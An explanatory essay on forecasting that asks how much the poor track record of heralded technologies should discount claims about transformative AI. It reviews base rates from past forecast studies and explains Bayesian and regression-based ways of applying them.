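# How far the record of heralded technologies should discount claims about transformative AI

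## The question and the terms it needs

A technology is *heralded* if prominent people or publications said, before anyone knew the outcome, that it would have very large effects. Some heralded technologies had those effects, but many did not. *Flipping Flops* (2026), a note from MIT's urban planning department (DUSP), reviews 25 years of *MIT Technology Review*'s annual breakthrough lists and describes some picks as world-changing and others as failures. Artificial intelligence (AI) is also heralded, and forecasters disagree about how much the earlier disappointments should lower the probability they give to claims about it.

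### The sceptical argument and the usual reply

In its simplest form the sceptical argument has two premises:

Premise 1: Most heralded technologies did not have the effects that people announced for them.

Premise 2: AI is a heralded technology.

Conclusion: The claim that AI will have the effects people announce for it deserves a low probability.

Jeffrey Funk, who writes on the economics of new technologies, argued along these lines in *What's Behind Technological Hype?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2019). One of his cases is nuclear fusion, which had received more than $30 billion of US government research money without generating any electricity. He put AI, blockchain and driverless vehicles in a "new speculative bubble" and cited the troubles of Watson, IBM's AI division, which had overpromised in health care, according to the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In *Blinded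 by the Hype*, Vinsel and Funk later told readers who want to know the true value of AI to ignore the news and look at how the market judges it.

The conclusion follows only for someone who knows nothing else about AI. The usual reply is that we also know AI already has users, revenue and rising test scores, whereas most of the technologies that disappointed had little of the kind when people announced them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes an example of a rising score. The organisation METR measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The longest was 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026. On May 8, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's model Mythos.

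Funk could hardly object to evidence of this kind, since his 2019 article advises decision-makers to find out whether anyone has put a technology to use, what the customers report, how the suppliers' finances look, and whether cost and performance are improving. So both sides accept roughly the same facts as relevant. The question to settle, on which they differ, is how far those facts should change a forecast that starts from a record of disappointments.

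### Three levels of impact

Before anyone can weigh the evidence, the claim itself needs sharpening. The sentence "AI will change everything" can assert at least three things:

- Level 1, wide use: a large share of people or firms use the technology regularly. The credit card reached this level.
- Level 2, general-purpose impact: the technology changes many industries. Electricity and the computer did this.
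- Level 3, transformative impact: the technology changes society or economic growth as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Historians do not agree on any single technology that has done so alone.

A software vendor who says AI will be transformative may mean only that every office will soon have a chatbot. An economist may mean that AI will reorganise one industry after another over several decades. Some AI researchers mean a break in human history as large as the move from hunting and gathering to farming. A forecaster could reasonably assign a probability of 95% to the vendor's claim and 5% to the researchers' claim.

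Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found that "transformative" was used for several sizes of change and proposed a similar ladder. Their middle rung is the general-purpose technology, which economists define as one that starts with much room for improvement and ends up with wide use, many applications and many spillover effects on other fields. Their top rung matches level 3. Their bottom rung differs from level 1 because it covers drastic and practically irreversible change in a single domain. Their example is nuclear weapons, which permanently changed warfare and diplomacy though hardly anyone "uses" them. A count based only on adoption will therefore miss technologies that matter enormously without being widely used.

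At level 3, the highest level, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list the two revolutions and no single invention. The steam engine is a candidate, but researchers disagree about how much of the industrial revolution it accounts for, and clusters of technologies seem to have produced these transitions together with other changes in society. The record is therefore hard to interpret at this level. If no heralded technology ever reached it alone, the success rate among single technologies is zero, but that may mean either that such change is very rare or that single technologies are the wrong thing to count. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone lean towards treating AI as an exception of sorts, since "AI" refers to a method that yields many technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning.

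The yardstick for level 3 comes from Holden Karnofsky, who set it out in Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a post for the grantmaking organisation he helped to lead. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because that leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition that a technology can meet in any of three ways:

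- AI systems could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- They could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages worldwide in 2016.
- A technology that consists of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition itself.

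Karnofsky notes that neither definition strictly implies the other. They differ most in the detailed definition's clause about jobs, which concerns what systems can do. An AI able to perform most jobs would satisfy that clause on the day of its release, even if no firm had yet reorganised its work. Level 3 concerns what happens to society or growth, so a forecaster moving from the detailed definition to level 3 must also judge how AI will be deployed.

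He used such a large yardstick because two changes of this size have happened in roughly the last 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300. In his view, nobody should therefore dismiss a third as unprecedented. He stated his own claim modestly, as at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter Karnofsky's definition misunderstand how large a change it describes, perhaps because they have heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to something far smaller. People who distinguish the levels of impact still disagree about which one AI will reach. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts to place AI in 2040 on a scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which the credit card is at 7, electricity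 at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Together, these give about a 70% chance of an impact at least as large as electricity's and about a 35% chance of one at least as large as agriculture's. Which figure applies to the claim that "AI will change everything" depends on what the speaker meant.

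Past claims need the same sorting. A narrower version of the sceptical argument looks only at AI, and holds that because enthusiasts have overhyped it many times, the present forecasts are probably wrong too. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, answers that the history contains fewer such failures than people suppose. He grants that expectations of machines with human-level abilities ran too high between 1956 and 1973. But he says the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs with commercial uses in narrow fields, and that few experts of that decade were forecasting anything like human-level AI. He relies here on a review by his own organisation, which had a stake in the answer. Still, his distinction is fair, since a disappointment about expert systems is not a failed forecast of level 3.

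### The outside view

The sceptical argument is an instance of a general method. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision-makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They called this the inside view: the forecaster studies the plan, imagines how it will unfold and extrapolates. A forecaster who takes the *outside view* sets the details of the case aside and asks how a class of similar cases turned out. (Forecasters have since stretched the term to cover much looser reasoning, as Kokotajlo, in *Taboo “Outside View”*, complains.)

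Daniel Kahneman gives the standard illustration from his own life in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school curriculum on judgement and decision making. After about a year he asked each member to write down how long the draft would still take, and the answers ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He had just given an optimistic estimate himself, without connecting it to what he knew about those teams.

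The book took eight more years. Kahneman warns against making much of this, since the close match was surely a fluke. He defends the method on the general ground that the team could not have listed in advance the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic tangles that would delay it, but earlier teams had met similar troubles, and their completion times already included the resulting delays.

Planners have turned this idea into a procedure called *reference class forecasting*, whose main advocate is Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large construction projects. His *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) sets out three steps. The forecaster picks a *reference class*, meaning a set of similar past projects, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution.

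The first recorded use concerned a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters of Line 2 estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Ove Arup, a consultancy that reviewed the plan for the Scottish Parliament, looked at how far past rail projects had exceeded their budgets. Based on that record, adding 40% to the base cost, for a total of £357 million, would give an even chance of staying within budget, and adding 57%, for a total of £400 million, would give an 80% chance. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) puts the Edinburgh tram project's eventual overrun at 52% in real terms. That figure covers the whole project, not Line 2 alone, so it is only a rough check on Arup's numbers, but it is well above the promoters' 25% allowance.

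The method is harder to apply to technologies than to trams. Flyvbjerg and Budzier ask for at least 20 to 30 past projects, and rail planners can find that many. Someone forecasting level 1 or level 2 can probably find that many too, though the cases will resemble one another less than tram lines do. At level 3 there are only two precedents. Flyvbjerg concedes that new and unfamiliar technologies make the reference class hard to choose, and that the outside view may fail to predict outcomes without any historical precedent. The largest claims about AI are about such an outcome, or something close to it.

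### Bayes' rule in odds form

The share of successes in a reference class is its *base rate*. Kahneman calls a forecast taken from the base rate a baseline prediction. It is the prediction to make about a case when only its category is known, and he treats it as an anchor to adjust from. Karnofsky illustrates the same procedure with a founder who says a new company will be the next Google. Nearly all companies whose founders believe this fail to become anything like Google, so the claim starts with a very low probability. One can then ask what distinguishes this company from the others.

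Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability theory for revising a belief on new evidence, fixes the size of the adjustment. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

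Suppose the base rate is 10%, a number chosen only for this example. The prior odds are then 10% to 90%, or 1 to 9. Suppose also that the technology shows an encouraging sign, such as fast early sales, that is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The posterior odds are 5 to 9, and the probability is 5/(5 + 9), or about 36%.

Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose that of 100 heralded technologies, 10 succeeded and 90 disappointed, and that half of the successes (5) and a tenth of the disappointments (9) had fast early sales. Of these 14 technologies, 5 succeeded, which is again 36%. Evidence that is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false has raised the claim's probability from 10% to 36%, but the claim is still more likely false than true. Raising it to 50% would require a likelihood ratio of 9.

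The level of impact affects both the prior and the likelihood ratio in this calculation. A level with a base rate of 1% starts at odds of 1 to 99, and the same evidence raises its probability only to about 5%. Having hundreds of millions of regular users nearly proves level 1, because that is almost the definition of level 1. It is much weaker evidence for level 3, since billions of people use plenty of technologies that have not changed the growth rate of the world economy. Much of the disagreement between sceptics and believers is about this difference in the strength of the evidence, and citing the number of users does not settle it.

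### What a discount can reduce

A *discount* is the difference between what a claim asserts and what a forecaster should accept. The sceptical argument concerns probability, but a claim about a technology usually also has a size and a date, and the size can be too large or the date too early independently of the other. Suppose a consultancy gives an 80% chance that AI will add 10% to a country's output by 2035. One critic may accept the size and the date but put the chance at 30%. Another may be nearly sure of a gain but expect only 2%. A third may expect the full 10%, but not until 2050.

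All three discounts would have applied to Kahneman's curriculum. Nobody on the team had considered that they might never finish, though the chance of that was about 40%. Completion took about four times as long as the typical estimate. By then the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used the book, so it had no benefit.

The UK Treasury builds two of these corrections into its rules for appraising public projects. Under the rules, as Flyvbjerg and Budzier quote them, appraisers should raise the estimated costs, and decrease and delay the estimated benefits. Nanotechnology is an example of a shortfall in size. In 2001 the US National Science Foundation forecast a market of $1 trillion by 2015. Funk reports that in 2019 the market for graphene and carbon nanotubes, the most hyped of the nanotechnologies, was far below $5 billion. He compares a forecast for the whole field with sales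 of two materials, so the gap between the two numbers overstates the shortfall. Firms were still making and selling these materials, so simply calling nanotechnology a "success" or "failure" would hide that the problem was the size of the market.

Speed and probability are harder to separate. A claim with a deadline fails if the technology is late, while delay never counts against a claim without one. Fusion had produced no electricity by 2019, which could mean that it will come late or that it will never come. The *realization rate*, the share of heralded technologies that reached a stated level of impact by a stated date, is therefore meaningful only when both the level and the date are given. In 2019, Funk listed electric vehicles among the technologies people had expected too much from, and noted that their market share was still modest. Someone who repeats his count ten years later may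 have to classify them as having met expectations.

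## How often heralded technologies delivered, by measure

To calculate a realization rate, someone has to list heralded technologies and check what became of each. The closest attempts track the technologies on an industry list, compare old forecasts with what happened, or review the history of invention. Their rates range from about 1% to about 80%, largely because their definitions of success differ.

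### Technologies on Gartner's lists

Gartner, a technology research firm, has published a "hype cycle" for emerging technologies every year since 1995. It places each technology on a curve that rises to a peak of inflated expectations, drops into a trough of disillusionment and then climbs to a plateau, where the technology is in ordinary use. Gartner bases each placement on stock market activity, media citations and client enquiries, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. Since these all measure attention or confidence, Gartner's lists of technologies are a fair record of what the industry was heralding at the time. The plateau corresponds roughly to level 1, wide use.

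Using Gartner's data, The Economist found in August 2024 that about a fifth of technologies had followed the curve from excitement through disappointment to wide use. Of those that fell into disappointment, six in ten did not recover.

The Economist's figure of a fifth counts only technologies that reached wide use after a slump. It is not a realization rate, because it leaves out any that went straight from excitement to wide use. Suppose that both of The Economist's figures describe the same 100 technologies and that "recovering" means reaching wide use. Then 20 technologies recovered. They make up four tenths of those that slumped, so 50 slumped. On these figures, the realization rate could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the 50 that never slumped caught on, to 70%, if all of them did. The 40% recovery rate applies only to technologies that have already slumped.

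*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), by the venture capitalist Michael Mullany, reviews Gartner's hype cycle lists. Mullany had looked for a similar retrospective and found nothing useful. His firm, Icon Ventures, says Gartner's predictions held up "not that well." But Gartner was predicting each technology's position on the curve as well as picking the important ones, so a technology could succeed even if Gartner's prediction about it was wrong. Speech recognition, for example, looked almost ready in 1995 but took decades longer to mature. From the same list, object-oriented programming (a way of organising code) became so common that it now attracts little notice, while emergent computing disappeared from public view.

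Mullany also found that Gartner's lists missed major technologies even as these were becoming mainstream, according to the summary in *Worth Reading* (2020), a post on a networking blog. Such omissions lower the *hit rate*, the share of later successes that a source heralded, but don't change the realization rate of the listed technologies. If other people were heralding the missing technologies, though, Gartner's lists would leave out some heralded technologies that succeeded, and their realization rate could understate the rate for heralded technologies overall.

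A technology can also drop off the lists because it succeeded. In 2015 Gartner stopped publishing its hype cycle for big data, the analysis of very large datasets. Gartner analyst Burton said big data had become prevalent and was no longer an emerging technology (BigDATAwire, 2015). A researcher who treated every dropped entry as a failure would have misclassified one of the decade's more obvious level 1 successes.

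### Forecasts checked against events

Old forecasts are easier to score than list entries, since each one specifies an event and usually a date. The best-known set is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century.

Richard Albright asked a panel of technologists and futurists to judge the list of forecasts from *The Year 2000* for his paper *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), eight experts independently scored each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had materialised, and a 3 meant one that might still come true. About 45% of the forecasts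 had an average score of 2 or lower, which counted as a pass.

Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, while no other field got above 50%. Cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business were among the four best-rated forecasts. The four worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright wondered whether Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, had made computing more predictable than other fields.

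The 45% is a rate for level 1 or for something easier. "Pervasive business use of computers" is a level 1 claim by its wording, but another of the top four forecasts, "multiple applications for lasers and masers", requires only that people find several uses for them.

Kahn and Wiener also stated how confident they were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive by 2000. In support, he cites their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That implies probabilities between about 17% and 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were more than 83% likely. If he is right, about half as many innovations arrived as they expected.

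They may have thought only that most items had a "great likelihood" of happening, perhaps 65–90%, in which case they were still overconfident, but less grossly. Nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same 100 items, so Muehlhauser cannot say whether their poor score of 45% was on hard questions or easy ones.

An older record gives a similar rate. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in that period with the outcomes and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technologies did significantly worse than predictions about the technologies themselves. Most of the successes on Kahn and Wiener's list are technologies that arrived and found users, whereas claims at level 2 or level 3 are about what follows. A rate based on arrivals therefore probably overstates how often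 such claims come true.

Some of Wise's results do not favour the sceptic, though. Expecting little to change is also a forecast, and people in Wise's sample who predicted that things would stay as they were did not do significantly better than people who predicted change.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) is a larger check commissioned by Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy selected 17 documents from 1964 to 2000 that looked at least ten years ahead, though one contained no forecasts of its own. Mullins's team at Bryce Space and Technology extracted 761 usable forecasts from the other 16. The team established what had happened for 435 of them, usually from at least two sources, and a senior analyst reviewed each verdict.

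A forecast counted as a success if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1990 about the year 2000, this allowed anything from 1997 to 2003. Where the forecasters gave a range of dates, the team used that range. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 succeeded, or 35%. Technology forecasts did about as well as the rest, with 47 successes in 128, or 37%. Forecasts about the economy did worst, with 17 in 91. The team also scored 32 forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book and counted 12 successes, or 37.5%. That is reasonably close to the 45% from Albright's panel, given that the judges and the rule were different.

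Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, compared with the forecasters' 37%. The guesser picks a date between 1 and 36 years ahead for an event that will occur at some point within 59 years. This baseline favors the guesser because it assumes the event will happen, while many of the real forecasts were about events that never did. The forecasters therefore knew something, but much less than their confident wording suggests.

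### Accuracy by method and time horizon

The success rates in Mullins's data differ by how the forecasters worked:

- extrapolating a trend from numbers: 48% (38 of 80)
- describing a trend without numbers: 41% (15 of 37)
- models: 38% (41 of 109)
- games and scenarios: 30% (40 of 133)
- asking experts: 16% (10 of 61)

These figures may reflect particular documents as much as methods. Nearly all the expert forecasts come from a single 1964 RAND study, and all the trends without numbers come from one NASA report. Mullins concludes that every method beat a random guess, but the statistical test does not support this for experts. The test checked whether each method did significantly *worse* than the guess. The experts did slightly worse, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the report counts them as passing.

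Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, including Mullins, earlier studied 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). They too found quantitative methods more accurate. But expert methods produced the highest number of forecasts that eventually came true, and they concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. The newer data in Mullins point the other way. Leaving out a few extreme cases, 19 of 58 expert forecasts ever came true, against 52 of 78 extrapolations from numbers. Because the experts' record rests on one document, it would be rash to treat either result as settled.

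The two studies also seem to disagree on time horizon. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts over shorter horizons were more accurate. Mullins found almost no difference, with success rates of 34% for forecasts of exactly 10 years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for more than 20. The studies probably differ because Mullins looked only at forecasts of ten years or more, and most of the loss of accuracy may come before that point. The scoring rule also favors long forecasts, since a ten-year forecast could miss by 3 years and still count as a success, while a thirty-year forecast could miss by 9. The similar rates therefore do not mean that people can date an event thirty years away as precisely as one ten years away.

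Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. Together with Albright's 80%, this finding gives some reason to expect claims about computing to come true more often than forecasts in general, at least when the claim is that a technology will arrive and find use.

### Inventions that might have transformed the world

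All the rates so far concern level 1 or less. The most direct attempt to estimate a rate for level 3 is Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He took a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story of how they would fundamentally alter the world. He grouped these into distinct categories and counted how many had in fact transformed the world on a par with the Industrial Revolution or the invention of writing. He made all these judgements himself, and calls the definitions subjective.

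He arrives at a rate of 17.8% within fifty years for potentially transformative inventions and 1.25% for historic inventions of any kind. His weighted mean of the two is 13.67%, so he must have given the first rate about three quarters of the weight. The 17.8% rate is the relevant one for heralded technologies, because most inventions on a general timeline never looked as if they might transform the world.

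Both numbers come from an estimator designed for small samples:

estimated rate = (successes + 0.5) / (cases + 1)

If none of 39 technologies transformed the world, the estimator gives the fortieth a 0.5/40, or 1.25%, chance of doing so. Dividing successes by cases would give 0%, which would mean that the fortieth cannot transform the world, and 39 cases are far too few to show that.

The extra terms come from Bayesian statistics. Before looking at any cases, the forecaster adopts a *Jeffreys prior*, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which is a spread of belief over all rates from 0 to 1 that leans towards the two extremes and averages one half. The formula gives the average of this spread after the forecaster updates it on the cases. This is the same as adding one imaginary case that was half a success.

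The 39 cases with no successes are only an illustration. Freitas-Groff counts past transformations as successes, so the record behind his own 1.25% includes some. Quite different records can give the same figure. For example, 1 success in 119 cases also gives 1.25% (1.5/120).

With few successes, the choice of prior can matter more than the evidence. Another common prior treats all rates as equally likely at the start and estimates the rate as (successes + 1) / (cases + 2). For no successes in 39 cases, that gives 1/41, or 2.4%, nearly double the first formula's estimate. For 20 successes in 100 cases, the two formulas give 20.3% and 20.6%, a negligible difference. The prior matters for level 3 because it has few successes. Freitas-Groff puts the 99th percentile for potentially transformative inventions at 53.7%, so it is hard to rule out a rate far above 17.8% on his data.

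His figures also oddly give a higher chance of transformation within ten years of the invention (19.5%) than within fifty (17.8%), although anything that happens within ten years also happens within fifty. This matters little if one reads both as "somewhere below a fifth", but the figures are not reliable to a decimal place.

The number of successes is also disputable. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's list implies that no single invention has reached level 3. If so, the estimated success rate depends entirely on the number of cases and the prior. It would be 1.25% with thirty-nine candidates and 5% with nine.

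### Vague claims, hindsight and open cases

Vague forecasts can raise or lower the measured success rates. They are easy to fulfil, which should raise the rates. Muehlhauser notes that Albright's panel agreed least on ambiguous entries, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". The panellists also differed greatly in how many of the 100 innovations they thought had occurred. However, the RAND study of 1964 has some of the vaguest forecasts in the sample and one of the lowest success rates. It predicted that by 1984 the military would have a lightweight, rocket-type weapon for individual soldiers. The bazooka had fitted that description since 1942, and Mullins reports that the researchers assumed they must be misreading such forecasts.

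Counts may also leave out vague or obscure forecasts. Mullins's team could not determine whether about 43% of the usable forecasts had come true, because it lacked time or good information. The overall success rate would fall from 35% to 20% if all of these had failed, and rise to about 63% if all had succeeded. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range between them is far wider than any difference between the methods.

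Hindsight can bias a list of heralded technologies if people compile it after the outcomes are known. Gartner, Kahn and Wiener, and the forecasters in Mullins's documents all wrote their lists beforehand, so nobody could remove the failed predictions later. Some selection remains, because Open Philanthropy chose its documents partly for their analytical rigour. A random sample of forecasts from the same decades would probably have done worse.

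Freitas-Groff's figure of 17.8% is much more exposed to selection bias. It relies on a timeline of historic inventions that somebody later found worth recording, which may well omit flops that contemporaries thought would change everything. He may also have passed over some inventions on the timeline because they no longer look as if they could have changed the world. Either omission would remove failures from the count and make the figure too high. He also chose inventions that look potentially transformative today, whether or not anyone heralded them at the time. He considers his figure about right for AI, or perhaps a bit low, because there is further evidence in AI's favour. That may be so, but such evidence belongs in the likelihood ratio and should not raise the base rate.

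Some heralded technologies may still succeed. A Gartner analyst told The Irish Times that a hype cycle can last from 10 to 30 years, and that software for managing customer relationships took about 20 to become a norm in business. On that timescale, many of the technologies Gartner listed in the 2010s have not had enough time to prove themselves. Counting them as failures makes the success rate too low. Leaving them out keeps only the technologies that caught on or failed quickly, and it is hard to say which way that biases the rate. Wise generously counted predictions in the process of fulfilment along with fulfilled ones, and the total still came to less than half of all the predictions.

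In Mullins, about 35% of the forecasts came true within the allowed window, but about 56% (236 of 423, again without the extreme cases) had come true at some date by the time the team checked. So a substantial part of the shortfall consists of events that happened earlier or later than predicted. Mullins also found that forecasters were about as likely to predict too late a date as too early a one, but this comparison includes only events that had already occurred. Something predicted for 1990 that finally arrives in 2040 would be very late, but in 2018 it was missing from the comparison. The true balance therefore probably leans towards lateness.

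For level 1, some of these corrections raise the rate and others lower it. A rate between a third and a half seems reasonable for technology in general, with a higher one for computing. For level 3, most of the problems suggest a rate below 17.8%, but the data are too thin to say how far below. None of these studies measures level 2, though many serious claims about AI are level 2 claims that it will be the next electricity. A forecaster has to use judgement to place that rate somewhere between the other two.

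| Study | Cases | Judge | Standard of success | Level | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | Technologies in Gartner's data | The Economist | Excitement, slump, then wide use | 1, by one path only | About 20% (compatible with a realization rate of 20–70%) |
| Albright | 100 innovations forecast in 1967 | Panel of eight experts | Average score of "Okay" or better | 1 or lower | About 45%; about 80% in computers and communication |
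| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Wise | Fulfilled or in the process of fulfilment | Mixed | Under 50%; lower for effects |
| Mullins, technology only | 128 forecasts of ten years or more | Analysts at Bryce | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | Mostly 1 or lower | 37% |
| Mullins, all subjects | 435 forecasts of ten years or more | Analysts at Bryce | The same | Not comparable | 35%; about 56% at any date |
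| Freitas-Groff, potentially transformative | Categories of invention | Freitas-Groff | On a par with the Industrial Revolution or writing | 3 | 17.8% |
| Freitas-Groff, any historic invention | Inventions on a timeline | Freitas-Groff | The same | 3 | 1.25% (weighted mean of both: 13.67%) |

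## How a base rate becomes a discount

A forecaster who knows that a fifth of comparable claims came true still has to decide how to apply that rate to the next one. Take again the consultancy that gives an 80% chance that AI will add 10% to a country's output by 2035. Suppose that 20% of similar claims came true by the stated date, and that the technologies behind them added 1% to output on average. (Both figures are invented.) The forecaster can multiply the claimed 80% by the 20% rate, start from 20% and update on evidence, or shrink the claimed 10% gain toward the 1% average. The three procedures give different answers because they rest on different assumptions.

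### Multiplying the claim by the rate

The quickest method is to multiply the claimant's confidence by the base rate. If a consultancy is 80% sure of a claim and 20% of such claims have come true, this gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%. Someone who knew only that a consultancy had made such a claim would estimate 20%. Oddly, they would lower that to 16% on learning that the consultancy was 80% sure, or to 10% if it was only 50% sure. No claimant, however well informed, could raise the estimate above the base rate.

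Multiplying a new claim's stated confidence by the share of past claims that came true gives roughly the right answer if past claimants were nearly certain. Kahn and Wiener were probably 90–95% confident in the claims on their list, and 45% came true. Multiplying the two gives about 42%, which is close enough to 45%. But if cautious forecasters gave each of their claims a 50% chance and half came true, their confidence matched their accuracy, and multiplication would still cut their next 50% to 25%.

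The correct multiplier is the realization rate divided by the average confidence of the past claims. This ratio is about 0.49 for Kahn and Wiener and exactly 1 for the cautious forecasters. If past consultancies were also 80% sure on average, the ratio in the example is 0.25 and the discounted probability is 20%, the same as the base rate. People who herald technologies seldom state how sure they are, so the ratio is usually a guess.

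Multiplication is also correct when the claim has an unstated condition. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, noted that experts often assume normal conditions without saying so, and disown the forecast if conditions change. Perhaps the consultancy means that the gain has an 80% chance if the technology works as its developers hope. If 20% of such technologies work, and the gain cannot happen otherwise, then the chance of the gain is 16%. The 20% must then be the share of technologies that worked, not the share that had the announced effect.

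### Starting from the rate and updating

The second procedure treats 20% as prior odds of 1 to 4 and applies Bayes' rule. Say the technology has many paying customers after a year, which was true of 60% of past successes and 20% of past disappointments. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the posterior odds are 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%.

The consultancy's own 80% does not appear in this calculation. It could be added only as another piece of evidence, weighted by how often consultancies are 80% sure of things that later happen compared with things that don't. If they are that sure equally often in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1 and their confidence can be ignored.

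This procedure assumes that the forecaster has the right class and knows how common the evidence was among its successes and failures. In practice, forecasters often make up the likelihood ratio, so a believer and a sceptic can start from the same prior and reach whatever probabilities they like. The procedure also goes wrong when pieces of evidence overlap. Suppose favourable press coverage is twice as common among successes as among disappointments. Doubling the odds from 3 to 4 to 6 to 4 would raise the probability from 43% to 60%. But if journalists write favourably about a technology because it has customers, the coverage adds nothing once we know about the customers, and the probability should stay at 43%.

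### Moving the size towards the class average

Neither calculation touches the claimed size of 10%. For that, Kahneman and Tversky offer a correction for regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme predictions to be followed by less extreme outcomes. It begins like reference class forecasting, with the average and spread of outcomes in a class of similar cases, and adds three steps:

1. Make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand.
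2. Assess how well such estimates predict outcomes, as a correlation between 0 (not at all) and 1 (perfectly).
3. Move the estimate towards the class average by this formula:

corrected estimate = class average + correlation × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Their example is a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when books of its type sell 4,000 on average. If there are no records from which to calculate the correlation, they suggest asking how often the publisher could pick the better seller of two manuscripts. For a publisher who is right 80% of the time, the rough substitute is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

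In the consultancy's case, suppose we can use claims of this kind to pick the technology with the larger effect in 65% of pairs. The score is then 0.3, and the corrected gain is 1% + 0.3 × 9% = 3.7% of output.

I would not trust even 3.7%, however, when the claims come from enthusiasts.

The formula assumes that the publisher matched the estimate to an impression, so an editor who found only one manuscript in twenty more impressive predicts sales in the top 5%. It does not correct for claims that are generally too high. If the average claim in the class was 8% and the average outcome 1%, a typical claim should be cut to 1%, but the formula cuts it only to 3.1%. Using the claim's rank among past claims fixes this. If a quarter of past claims were larger than the consultancy's, and a quarter of past technologies added more than 2% to output, the formula should be applied to 2% instead of 10%,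 which gives 1.3%.

Estimates need some correction even when nobody exaggerates, as the charity evaluator GiveWell argued in a 2011 post, *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*. One reason is a selection effect that *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* explains. Whoever picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. If ten technologies will each add nothing to output, and honest estimates of their effects have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the highest estimate will average about 1.5 points. People who herald the technology that looks best will therefore usually be disappointed.

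Kahneman and Tversky admit that a corrected forecast will hardly ever predict an exceptional outcome. They answer that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional. This is a good answer for a publisher with hundreds of books, but less comforting for level 3, where the question is whether an exceptional outcome will happen. Still, the correction applies to the best guess and leaves most of the range of outcomes open. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case is √(1 − correlation²) times as wide as the range for the class. With a correlation of 0.3, it is still 95% as wide, so a forecaster who lowers the best guess to 1.3% has not ruled out 10%.

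They also warn that nobody had systematically tested the procedure, and that hindsight makes people overestimate how predictable outcomes were. A forecaster who guesses the correlation will therefore probably guess too high and discount too little.

### Discounting twice

All of these procedures require a starting claim or rate that does not already include the discount. Otherwise, the forecaster applies the discount twice.

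Suppose an analyst starts from the 20% base rate, updates on the paying customers and publishes a forecast of 43%. A reader who remembers that most heralded technologies disappoint multiplies this by 20% and gets about 9%. The reader has counted the same record twice, because the forecast already includes the base rate. The 43% may be wrong for other reasons, such as too generous a likelihood ratio. A comment under *How much do you believe your results* describes a similar case, in which someone measures some effects and uses the prior for the rest. The resulting estimate needs no further shrinking.

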